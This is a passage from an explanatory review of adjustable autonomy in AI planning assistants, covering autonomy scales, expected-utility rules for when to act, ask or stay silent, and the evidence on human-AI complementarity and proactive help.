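# Agents that support human planning: adjustable autonomy, dependence and intrusion

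## Autonomy, planning and two directions of dependence

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its situation and acts on it to pursue a goal. A plan is a set of actions, usually with an order and often with times, meant to achieve the goal. An agent that plans for someone faces many separate decisions, and for each one it can decide alone, ask, advise, or leave the decision to the person. Adjustable autonomy means changing, during the work, who makes which decisions. Researchers have studied it since at least the late 1990s, at first for space missions, robots and office software. Assistants that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT, have made it an everyday problem.

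*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with access to its user's calendar, email and other services. The user asks it to organise a busy week in which work, family and personal activities compete for the same hours. The plan is the new week, and every entry that might move is a decision within it. The assistant knows some of the user's preferences because the user stated them. It has to infer others from past behaviour, and it may mistake a passing constraint for a lasting preference. Moving a routine appointment, say a dental check-up on Tuesday, may be acceptable, while cancelling an important meeting, say one with a client on Thursday, may not. The assistant saves the user very little work if it asks about every decision, but if it never asks, it will eventually cancel the wrong meeting.

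### Two senses of autonomy

In most of this literature, an agent's autonomy is the extent to which it makes decisions without a person's involvement. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, define adjustable autonomy as varying that extent. Authors disagree about who may vary it. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, point out that some reserve the term for systems in which only the human sets the level, while others use it for any way of sharing the choice. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Coactive Design*, let either side start an adjustment, and this wider sense fits the assistant better. The user may tell it to leave client meetings alone, or the assistant may hand the user a decision about Thursday because it has little idea what the user wants that day. Giving a particular decision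 to another party, or taking it back, is called a transfer of control.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) separates two meanings of autonomy that everyday talk conflates: self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without outside help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A Roomba that vacuums a room unaided is self-sufficient at vacuuming. NASA engineers tightly controlled the Mars rover, so it had little self-directedness. Frasheri and colleagues give a stronger version of self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals.

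The assistant is self-sufficient in cancelling the client meeting because it can find the entry, write a polite apology and send it. Whether it may do so is a matter of self-directedness. An assistant can also have the freedom to act without the competence. For example, a user might tell it to arrange the evenings however it thinks best for the family, even though it doesn't know which school event matters to whom.

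An agent can therefore have reason to ask either because it does not know the answer or because the decision is not its to make. More information removes only the first reason. Even if an assistant could perfectly predict the user's choice about the client, the user might still want to make that choice personally. When researchers speak of adjusting autonomy, they generally mean self-directedness, since an agent's permissions can change in a moment, while its abilities usually take longer to change.

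Both kinds of autonomy are relative to a task. The driverless cars that entered the DARPA Urban Challenge race had to find their own way round a set course, and people called them fully autonomous. Johnson and colleagues remark that the same cars might have been far from autonomous at going to the shop for groceries. They add that nearly any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

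### The ten-level scale

The best-known attempt to measure autonomy comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. Nobody then knew how to build a machine that could do such work alone, so they set out the arrangements between full human control and full automation. Their original table ran to three pages and listed what the human and the computer each do. Later authors shortened it to a list of ten levels that describes only the computer's part.

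| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
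| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 5, the assistant drafts a cancellation of the client meeting but sends nothing until the user approves. At level 6, it tells the user it will send the cancellation at noon unless they object. At level 7, it cancels the meeting and then tells the user. This would be sensible for the dental check-up but alarming for the client meeting. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of the user's silence. If the user is on a plane until the evening, the meeting stays on the calendar at level 5 but is cancelled at level 6.

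Sheridan and Verplank drew up their levels for what the table's title called "a single elemental decisive step". A week contains dozens of such steps, so the assistant as a whole can't be assigned one level. Mirsky and colleagues note that even within a single decision, authority may differ between gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and carrying it out. For example, the assistant might be allowed to read the calendar at any time but need approval before messaging the client.

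The order of the levels is not entirely reliable either. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. At level 3, the assistant might show three versions of the week, none of which includes the client meeting. The user could choose among them, but might well have more say at level 6, where they could see the meeting and have a morning to object. The scale is still useful for describing single decisions, but it is a poor measure of anything larger. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it.

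### Expected utility

The scale does not help the assistant choose a level. Most methods in this field use expected utility to make that choice. Utility is a number representing how good an outcome is for the people concerned. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the assistant thinks it 80% likely that the user would want the client meeting cancelled. Let a cancellation that the user wants be worth 10, one that the user does not want −50, and leaving the meeting in place 0. Let a question cost 3, for the interruption, and suppose that the user always answers correctly. (All these numbers are invented.) Then:

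- Cancel without asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2
- Ask first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 3 = 5

For the meeting, the assistant should ask. For the dental check-up, suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants it moved, a right move is worth 4 and a wrong one −5. Moving it without asking has an expected utility of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−5) = 3.1, and asking first has one of 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, so the assistant should move it without asking. Asking is better when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the utility lost by asking, which is 3 in both cases. That product is 10 for the meeting and 0.5 for the check-up.

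*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) traces this rule for handing over a decision to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, and contrasts it with a simpler rule under which the agent gives up control whenever its uncertainty is high. The simpler rule goes wrong when little is at stake. If the assistant had no better than even odds of guessing right about the check-up, moving it unasked would have an expected utility of −0.5 and asking one of −1. The assistant would do best to leave the appointment alone, but the simpler rule would make it interrupt the user.

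The calculation assumes that the user will answer immediately, but Scerri and colleagues don't assume that the user will answer promptly or at all. An agent that hands over a decision can't be sure when the reply will come or how good it will be, and if it asked by email, it may not know whether the user has read the message. The wait cost is what may be lost while the decision remains unmade, such as the client's last free afternoon. It can be high even for a question that looked worth asking.

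### Dependence in two directions

In *Adjustable autonomy in real-world multi-agent environments*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) stated the field's problem concisely. They wanted an agent to exploit human abilities "without becoming overly dependent and intrusive". Both adjectives describe the agent, but readers today, used to worries about people depending too much on chatbots, can easily take "dependent" to describe the human.

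Waiting for human input was a practical problem in Electric Elves, an office system whose agents worked in teams to reschedule meetings for a research group. The input could prevent serious errors, but only if it arrived in time, and one agent waiting for its user could disrupt the arrangements of all the others.

This use of the word is based on a definition by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who treats dependence as the complement of autonomy. As Frasheri and colleagues restate it, an agent is not autonomous from another agent with respect to a task if it lacks an ability, knowledge or an external resource that the task requires and relies on the other agent to supply it. The assistant doesn't know how much the client matters and relies on the user to tell it. This need for a person's input is the agent's dependence. Dependence isn't bad in itself, and in the calculation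 above the assistant does better by asking about the meeting than by acting alone. It becomes excessive when the agent asks or waits more than the answer justifies, as it would over the check-up.

Castelfranchi's definition also applies when the person depends on the agent, which is the case many later researchers fear. A dependent person is less able or less ready to do the work, or to check it, without the agent. Mirsky and colleagues warn that success at the immediate task can conceal this dependence, and they want evaluations to measure whether people keep their skills once the assistance stops. Users notice the same day when an assistant depends on them too much, because it annoys them, but they may not notice their own dependence until the assistant fails. Dependence also differs from over-reliance, which is following an agent's advice when it is wrong. A user who approves one bad cancellation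 in a hurry has over-relied on the assistant but may still be able to run the calendar without it.

Intrusion is help that takes attention, privacy or a decision from a person who did not want to give it up. The assistant takes attention when it asks the user a ninth question in one morning. It takes privacy when it searches the user's personal messages for clues about the client, or tells the client that the user has a medical appointment. It takes a decision when it cancels the meeting without asking. Needless questions are both dependent and intrusive, which is presumably why the 2001 paper names the two problems together, but either can occur alone. An assistant that asks once and then waits silently until Friday is too dependent but hardly intrusive, while cancelling the meeting without asking is intrusive but involves no dependence on the user.

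People differ in how much they mind giving up a decision. In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) tested agents that learned from their users what to do when someone was running late for a meeting, and whether to confirm the action first. They argued that always confirming would overwhelm people with requests about trivial decisions. They reported results for two of the more experienced users. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user tended to want something different each time, such as a five-minute delay for one meeting and a cancellation for the next. That user's agent kept guessing wrong and got no autonomy. Two people are too few to generalise from, but a single fixed setting would have suited one of them badly.

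Fixing one of these faults can also cause another. Suppose the user complains about constant questions, and the developer responds by letting the assistant act on its best guess. The interruptions stop, but the assistant wrongly deletes a client meeting. To improve the guesses, the developer lets the assistant read the user's private correspondence, which gives the user fewer unwanted changes but less privacy. If the guesses become very good, the user has less and less reason to look at the calendar, and after some months may no longer know why the week is arranged as it is. How often this happens is a question for experiments.

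Bringing back approvals to keep the user involved is unlikely to help once the user has lost track of the calendar. Mirsky and colleagues observe that passing a decision up to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, and this user lacks at least the context. The expected-utility calculation favoured asking on the assumption that the user always answers correctly. If the user instead approves whatever the assistant proposes, asking about the client meeting prevents no mistakes and still interrupts them. The expected utility of asking then falls from 5 to −2 − 3 = −5, which is worse than cancelling the meeting without asking.

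## What it means for a person and an agent to complement each other

Asking the user about the client meeting is worthwhile only if the user's answer improves the assistant's guess. Researchers use the term complementarity when a person and an agent do better together than either does alone. Augmentation requires only that the pair do better than the person alone, so the pair may still do worse than the agent alone.

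Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, also distinguish augmentation from complementarity, which they call "synergy". They accept that augmentation can be the right thing to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A doctor who has to sign the diagnosis anyway mainly needs to know whether the software helps. Someone who could hand over their calendar entirely needs to know about complementarity, because if the pair does worse than the assistant alone, the person is putting in effort that makes the schedule worse.

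*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that people can judge complementarity only from results, after the work is done. A user who corrects the assistant twenty times a week may feel indispensable, but can't tell whether the corrections help without a record of how they turned out.

### A hundred calendar entries

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user and the assistant each judge whether each of 100 calendar entries can be moved without causing trouble later. The user is right about 70 and the assistant about 80. Both are right about 58, only the user about 12, only the assistant about 22, and neither about 8.

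A perfect arbiter, who picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, would score 58 + 12 + 22 = 92. In practice the arbiter is usually the user, who sees the assistant's answer and decides which to follow. Since these are yes-or-no questions, the two disagree only on the 34 entries where exactly one of them is right. If the user picks the right answer in *s* of those 34 and keeps the shared answer everywhere else, the pair scores 58 + *s*. The pair beats the user alone if *s* is more than 12, and the assistant alone if *s* is more than 22, or about 65% of the disagreements.

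A user who tossed a coin at every disagreement would choose correctly in 17 of them on average, and the pair would score 75. That is five more than the user alone, so even choosing at random can produce augmentation, but it is five fewer than the assistant alone. A user who always gave way would score exactly 80. To do better, the user has to overrule the assistant sometimes and be right in more than half of those cases. For example, overruling it 15 times, 10 of them correctly, would give 80 + 10 − 5 = 85.

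That takes some independence of judgement. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. A coin flip had decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the specialists went with the agent 86% of the time. Following the agent was no error there, since either option was defensible. But a user who sided with the assistant in 86% of the 34 disagreements, regardless of who was right, would bring the pair to about 79, slightly below the assistant alone. A later section covers this kind of over-reliance.

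### Different information and different errors

A person and an agent can complement each other either because they have different information or because they make different errors with the same information. For example, the person may know from a phone call that a client is unhappy, while the agent has read a year of emails that the person has forgotten. When both are looking at the same calendar, the person may forget about travel time, while the agent may mistake a joke for a request.

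How much the pair can gain depends on how much their errors overlap. In the next table, the user stays at 70 and the assistant at 80, and only the number of entries both get right changes.

| Both right | Only the user right | Only the assistant right | Neither right | Perfect arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 58 | 12 | 22 | 8 | 92 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

In the bottom row, the user is never right when the assistant is wrong, so no arbiter can improve on the assistant, even though the user is as accurate as before. A designer therefore can't judge from the two accuracy figures alone whether a user and an assistant will make a good pair.

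The perfect arbiter's score is an upper limit only when the choice is between two finished answers. Parties with different information can do better by pooling it. Suppose only the user knows that the client flies home on Friday, and only the assistant knows that every meeting room is full until Friday. Each alone would conclude that Wednesday's meeting can move to later in the week. Together they would see that it can't, and so correct an entry that both had got wrong.

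*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) used simulations to compare combining a person's and a machine's judgements within each case with assigning whole cases to one or the other. The simulated person and machine each learned to make decisions from their own set of input features. As the two sets overlapped more, combining judgements gained less and assigning whole cases gained more. A designer would therefore want to know what information the user has that the assistant lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to find out, by putting a value on the available information and checking whether one party's decisions contain any that the other has not used. If the user's corrections contained only information already in the calendar, there would be little point in asking for them.

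### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scores, the study converts each result into Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Across 370 such results, the pairs did better than the people alone by an average of 0.64, which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so on average they did not achieve complementarity.

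The average covers two kinds of task with different results. On deciding tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better party by 0.27. On creating tasks, where people made something open-ended such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. The gain on creating tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Planning a week involves both, since drafting the new week is a creating task and deciding about a particular appointment is a deciding task.

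Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The pair beat both parties by an average of 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Stronger people may also have benefited because the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. People who were better than the AI at classifying birds could match the better party by ignoring the AI entirely, whereas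 those judging reviews would have had to follow it every time.

Most of those systems predate the large language models that people use today. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out the outliers reduced this shortfall to 0.20. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so there is no good reason to think that the shortfall has grown, but it remains even with much more capable models.

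The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so the models it covers are generally older than those now on sale. Its results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular assistant.

The more useful finding is that pairs did better, relative both to people alone and to the better party alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to establish anything. The newer result is still a correlation, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, but it fits the arithmetic above. If each party works only on what it does better, nobody has to decide who is right in 34 disagreements. The wildfire experiment, described below under "Narrowing the options and leaving the choice to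 the person", tests another way to divide a decision.

Explanations look less promising. The 2024 study found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis links them to larger gains over people alone, while Mirsky and colleagues observe that they do not consistently produce complementarity and that a fluent explanation may persuade people without giving the real basis for the advice. These findings are compatible, because an explanation that only makes the user agree more often moves the pair's score towards the assistant's 80. That helps a user who would have scored 70 alone, but the pair can score above 80 only if the explanation makes the assistant's mistakes easier to spot.

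### Whether better agents leave the person anything to add

If pairs do worst where the AI is stronger, and the AI keeps getting stronger, complementarity should eventually disappear. Suppose the assistant improves until it is right about 95 of 100 entries, while the user stays at 70. Both might then be right about 67, only the user about 3, only the assistant about 28, and neither about 2. A perfect arbiter would score 98, just three more than the assistant. To beat the assistant alone, the user would have to choose the right answer in more than 28 of the 31 disagreements, or about 90%. Overruling the assistant would be right only three times in a hundred, so most people would do better to accept its answers.

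*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. In its model, τ_A is the AI's capability and λ is the overlap between its information and the person's. Above a threshold τ_aug, the AI is good enough to help the person, and above a second threshold τ_auto, it is good enough to replace them. The two can complement each other only when τ_A lies between these thresholds, which requires τ_aug to be lower than τ_auto. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, so this range starts at zero. As the overlap grows, τ_aug rises and τ_auto falls, so the range narrows.

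The upper threshold exists because the person in this model misuses the AI's advice. Above that threshold, the misuse does more harm than the person's own information can offset. The argument from improving agents therefore depends on how good the agent is, how badly people use its advice, and how much they know that the agent doesn't.

The best recent evidence for the argument comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Each of the eight tasks was an open-ended problem in a field such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The models and experts described their experiments in words, and the same coding agent always carried them out, so programming skill played no part. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.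 Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and another year at that rate would make the leading model about 37 times as efficient as those experts. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months.

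This is strong evidence that an agent can outperform specialists at work that seemed to require judgement. It is weaker evidence about complementarity, because the experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help, and TasteVal did not test a person and an agent working together. It provides equivalents of the 70 and the 80 in the calendar example, but not of the 58.

The transcripts suggest that the errors did differ. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An expert monitoring its work might have stopped it from pursuing improvements that were only noise, though nobody has tested this, and developers could presumably train a model to do its own checking.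 The results offer less support for the idea that people will supply the original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the models' final submissions and all of the experts', and it found no component in either group that was new to the literature.

TasteVal also gave contestants a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts, who never attempted this version, might have done worse too. Contestants also didn't have to decide which problem was worth working on.

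*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, tested something closer to that. Models had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the correct answer was the one experienced researchers preferred. Estimated agreement among people was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People have an advantage on this test because human preferences set the standard. The test can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

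Agents are also much better at some parts of a job than at others. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined coding agents' performance in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A laboratory could leave the monitoring to agents and have people write that code. The 2026 meta-analysis found that this kind of division was associated with better results.

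This is a rather weak argument that complementarity will last. The estimates don't include how often people would succeed at the same tasks, and the gaps are closing. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Part of that rise may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate, but a division of labour that made sense in March may well have been out of date by October.

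OpenAI's own researchers seem to have mixed views of agents' research ability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model. They also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September, OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This establishes who makes those decisions at OpenAI, but not whether people make them better than an agent would.

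Private information is a stronger reason to expect complementarity to last. However capable the assistant becomes, it can't work out from the calendar what a client said on the phone. But if the user passed that information on, the assistant might make a better decision than the user would. Private information is therefore a reason to ask the user for information, but only sometimes a reason to let the user make the final decision. How much information is private also depends on what the assistant is allowed to see. An assistant that listens to phone calls has less to ask, and the overlap λ goes up, but many users would refuse that intrusion.

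Preferences are different, because they determine what counts as a good answer. The assistant may become better than the user at judging whether a meeting can move without trouble, since that is largely a question of fact. But whether the client matters more this week than a daughter's school play depends on what the user cares about, which the assistant can only try to predict. Its predictions may become very good for a user with steady habits, but less so for one like the second user in the earlier experiment with meeting agents, whose wishes kept changing. A better model might have made better predictions from that user's history, but if someone has changed their mind since yesterday, the record may not show it, and the assistant will have to ask or risk getting it wrong.

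## Intrusion, and when to act, ask or stay silent

Asking the user can settle what an assistant can't predict, but it also interrupts them, which is harder to justify when they have requested nothing. Suppose the user opens an email in which the client suggests lunch on Thursday. The assistant could add the lunch to the calendar, offer to add it, or stay silent. All three kinds of intrusion, on attention, decisions and privacy, can arise here.

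An agent interrupts the user when it offers help. How disruptive this is depends on the timing as well as the offer, so even a useful offer can be unwelcome. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that programmers need considerable time to resume work after an interruption, and that the delay leads to more errors and frustration.

If the assistant accepts the lunch without asking, it makes the decision for the user. This may take none of the user's attention, and they may not find out for hours. They can still cancel, but the client will already have received the acceptance and will notice the change.

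The assistant also monitors the user, because it has to read the email to detect the lunch. It does this even when it stays silent, so a user who never receives an unwanted offer may still be monitored all day.

### The threshold for acting

The standard way to weigh unrequested help comes from Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), compares the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing. Both depend on *p*, the probability that the user wants the service, given the evidence the agent has. Suppose the outcomes have these utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

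| | User wants the help | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stay silent | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Leaving asking aside for now, the expected utilities are:

- Act: 1 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p*
- Stay silent: 0.3 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.7*p*

The two are equal when 0.8 = 1.5*p*, so the threshold is about 0.53. The assistant should add the lunch to the calendar if it is 60% sure that the user wants it there, but do nothing if it is only 50% sure.

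The general formula can be written in terms of two losses. *F* is what the user loses when the agent gives unwanted help instead of staying silent, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. *M* is what the user loses when the agent stays silent although they wanted help, here 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The threshold is *F* / (*F* + *M*). Doubling both losses leaves the threshold unchanged, so a designer only needs to know how bad unwanted help is relative to missed help.

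Horvitz expected the losses to change with the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the utility of unwanted help fell from 0.2 to 0, the threshold would rise to 0.59. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If the utility of silence when help is wanted fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would drop to 0.47. A larger screen can also lower the threshold, because an unwanted window is less likely to cover what the user is reading.

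*PRISM* (2026), a method for agents that offer help unprompted, similarly derives its threshold from the harm done by false alarms and by missed help. It counts silence as a mistake only when the user both needs help and is willing to accept it. A user who has forgotten about the lunch needs a reminder, but may well dismiss one during a phone call.

The table gives wanted help its full value of 1 whether or not the user notices it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, point out that people who aren't expecting help may not recognise it. In their example, a rescue commander needs a medical kit and would have to search every room on a floor. A robot knows where the kit is and can move it somewhere more convenient, but the commander still has to search unless she knows where it went. The robot therefore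 shows her what is in its wagon before leaving the kit in a room. Their method requires that the help reduce the person's own effort and that she can see that it does. It also counts the time she spends following what the robot is doing. Similarly, if an assistant books a restaurant for Thursday without telling the user, the user could make a second reservation.

### Asking, and waiting

Asking is usually a compromise. A question annoys a user who wants no help less than an unwanted action would, but it is less convenient than getting the right help immediately. With the utilities in the table, the expected value of asking is 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*. This equals the value of silence at *p* = 0.375 and the value of acting at about *p* = 0.71, so the assistant should stay silent below the first threshold, ask between the two, and act above the second.

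Now suppose the user is busy, and the utilities of asking fall to 0.6 and 0.5. Asking is then worth 0.5 + 0.1*p*, which is always less than the better of acting and staying silent, so the assistant should go back to the single threshold of 0.53. When it is 45% sure, it now stays silent instead of asking, but when it is 60% sure, it accepts the lunch without asking, which avoids interrupting the user but takes the decision away from them.

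Being busy might also make a wrong action worse, but reducing the utility of unwanted action to 0 only raises the threshold to 0.59, and the assistant would still accept the lunch. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, avoids this result by treating permission as a fixed limit. An agent may compare only actions the user has authorised, however large the expected benefit of others, though it may ask for permission it lacks. This seems right for accepting invitations, because an assistant that correctly predicts the user would say yes may still lack permission to say it for them. "Limits the user sets in advance" covers how users grant such permissions.

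Tang and colleagues add a fourth option, assisting, in which the agent offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. For example, the assistant could write a reply to the client and leave it unsent. This leaves the user more control than acting does, though a draft can still influence the decision.

Silence has another advantage, which the table leaves out. An agent that stays silent now can still help later. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the user wants the lunch in the calendar. Acting is worth 0.68, asking 0.76 and permanent silence 0.58. If the assistant waits until the user has finished reading, it may see them open the calendar or move on to something else. Suppose this shows for certain whether the user wants help, and the delay reduces the value of helping by 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, more than any of the other three options.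 The advantage shrinks if the user's behaviour reveals little, or if the delay does more harm because the client needs an answer within minutes.

### LookOut

Horvitz developed these ideas in LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's group had first trained the classifier on about 500 messages relevant to scheduling and 500 that were not. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. The user could also start LookOut by clicking an icon, so a wrong decision to stay silent was easy to correct.

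In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked questions aloud. The user could answer "sure" or "go away", or ignore it. If the user did not respond, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut estimated that the user was likely to want help, or when it detected a "hmm".

LookOut also delayed its offers of help to avoid making them too early. Horvitz's group recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the scheduling tools themselves. The time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, rising steeply for messages of medium length and then levelling off. LookOut used this curve to set the delay, and could fit a new one to a particular user. Length is a crude measure of how long someone needs to read a message, but the program could obtain it without interrupting anyone.

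Horvitz's twelve design principles include choosing a good moment to act, making the agent easy to dismiss, and limiting the harm from wrong guesses. One of the most useful is that an uncertain agent should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. If a message mentioned lunch "sometime next week", LookOut opened the calendar to that week and left the user to choose the day and time.

An assistant that does less can reasonably act at a lower probability, *p*, that the user wants help. Suppose that opening the right week is worth 0.7 to a user who wants help and 0.8 to one who doesn't. Opening the week is then better than staying silent when *p* exceeds 0.33, whereas creating a full appointment is better than silence only when *p* exceeds 0.53. Opening the week has the lower threshold because it does much less damage when the user doesn't want help, even though it is less useful when the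 user does.

The 1999 paper does not compare people working with and without LookOut. Evidence on how unrequested help affects people comes from studies of later systems.

### Experiments with programmers

Many of the recent experiments involve programming, where the editor gives an assistant a detailed view of what the person is doing. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a randomised study that compared an ordinary chat assistant that replied only when asked with versions that also made suggestions unprompted. The unprompted suggestions increased the number of tasks people completed by 12% to 18%. But when the assistant made suggestions more often, people's preference for it over the ordinary assistant fell by half, even though they still got more done.

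Pu and colleagues found no such gain in speed. They had 18 programmers each solve three problems with three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4. The first responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but also used a moving cursor to show where it was working and let people attach conversations to particular lines of code. The programmers took an average of about 17 minutes per problem, with no significant difference between the versions.

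The initiative did save some effort within each exchange. People spent about 35 seconds making sense of each response from the first version, compared with 20 and 19 seconds for the other two. This did not measurably shorten the work as a whole, perhaps because of the interruptions or because 18 people were too few to detect a modest gain.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the disruption at 1.56 for the version of the assistant that waited for requests, 4.61 for the one that took the initiative and 3.78 for the one that took the initiative and also showed what it was doing. Both versions that took the initiative were clearly more disruptive than the one that waited. Pu and colleagues conclude that showing the assistant's activity reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant, so the ratings support this only weakly.

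Several participants also felt that they had lost control. One described "fighting against the AI" over how to approach the problem, and another felt less ownership of the code the more the assistant did unasked. Four participants, including the second of these, said they could still steer the work towards their own goals. These complaints are more about who makes decisions than about distraction. Better timing alone would not resolve them, because an assistant that waits until someone finishes a line can still rewrite it in a way they didn't want.

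#### Which moments worked

The assistant in Pu and colleagues' study intervened unprompted 398 times. People used 53% of these interventions and ignored or failed to notice 35%, and the other 12% were disruptive. People responded most often after changing several lines at once (73%), writing a comment in the code (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the messages that arrived when they finished a block of code. Many of these messages only acknowledged the work and offered more help.

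Pauses in typing were a poor sign that people were free. Participants said they were often thinking hard about the design or a bug at those times, although the designers had assumed that a pause meant a low mental workload. Comments were also ambiguous, because some people wrote them as instructions to the assistant and others as notes to themselves.

Disruption also varied with the stage of the work. Debugging accounted for 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions, perhaps because a failed test gave the programmer and the agent something obvious to discuss. Writing new code accounted for the largest share of disruptions, 33%, but also for 38% of interactions. This is stronger evidence for offering help during debugging than for staying silent while people write new code.

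Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 professional developers doing their normal work for five days. Their assistant offered to improve the code at three kinds of moment, 229 times in all:

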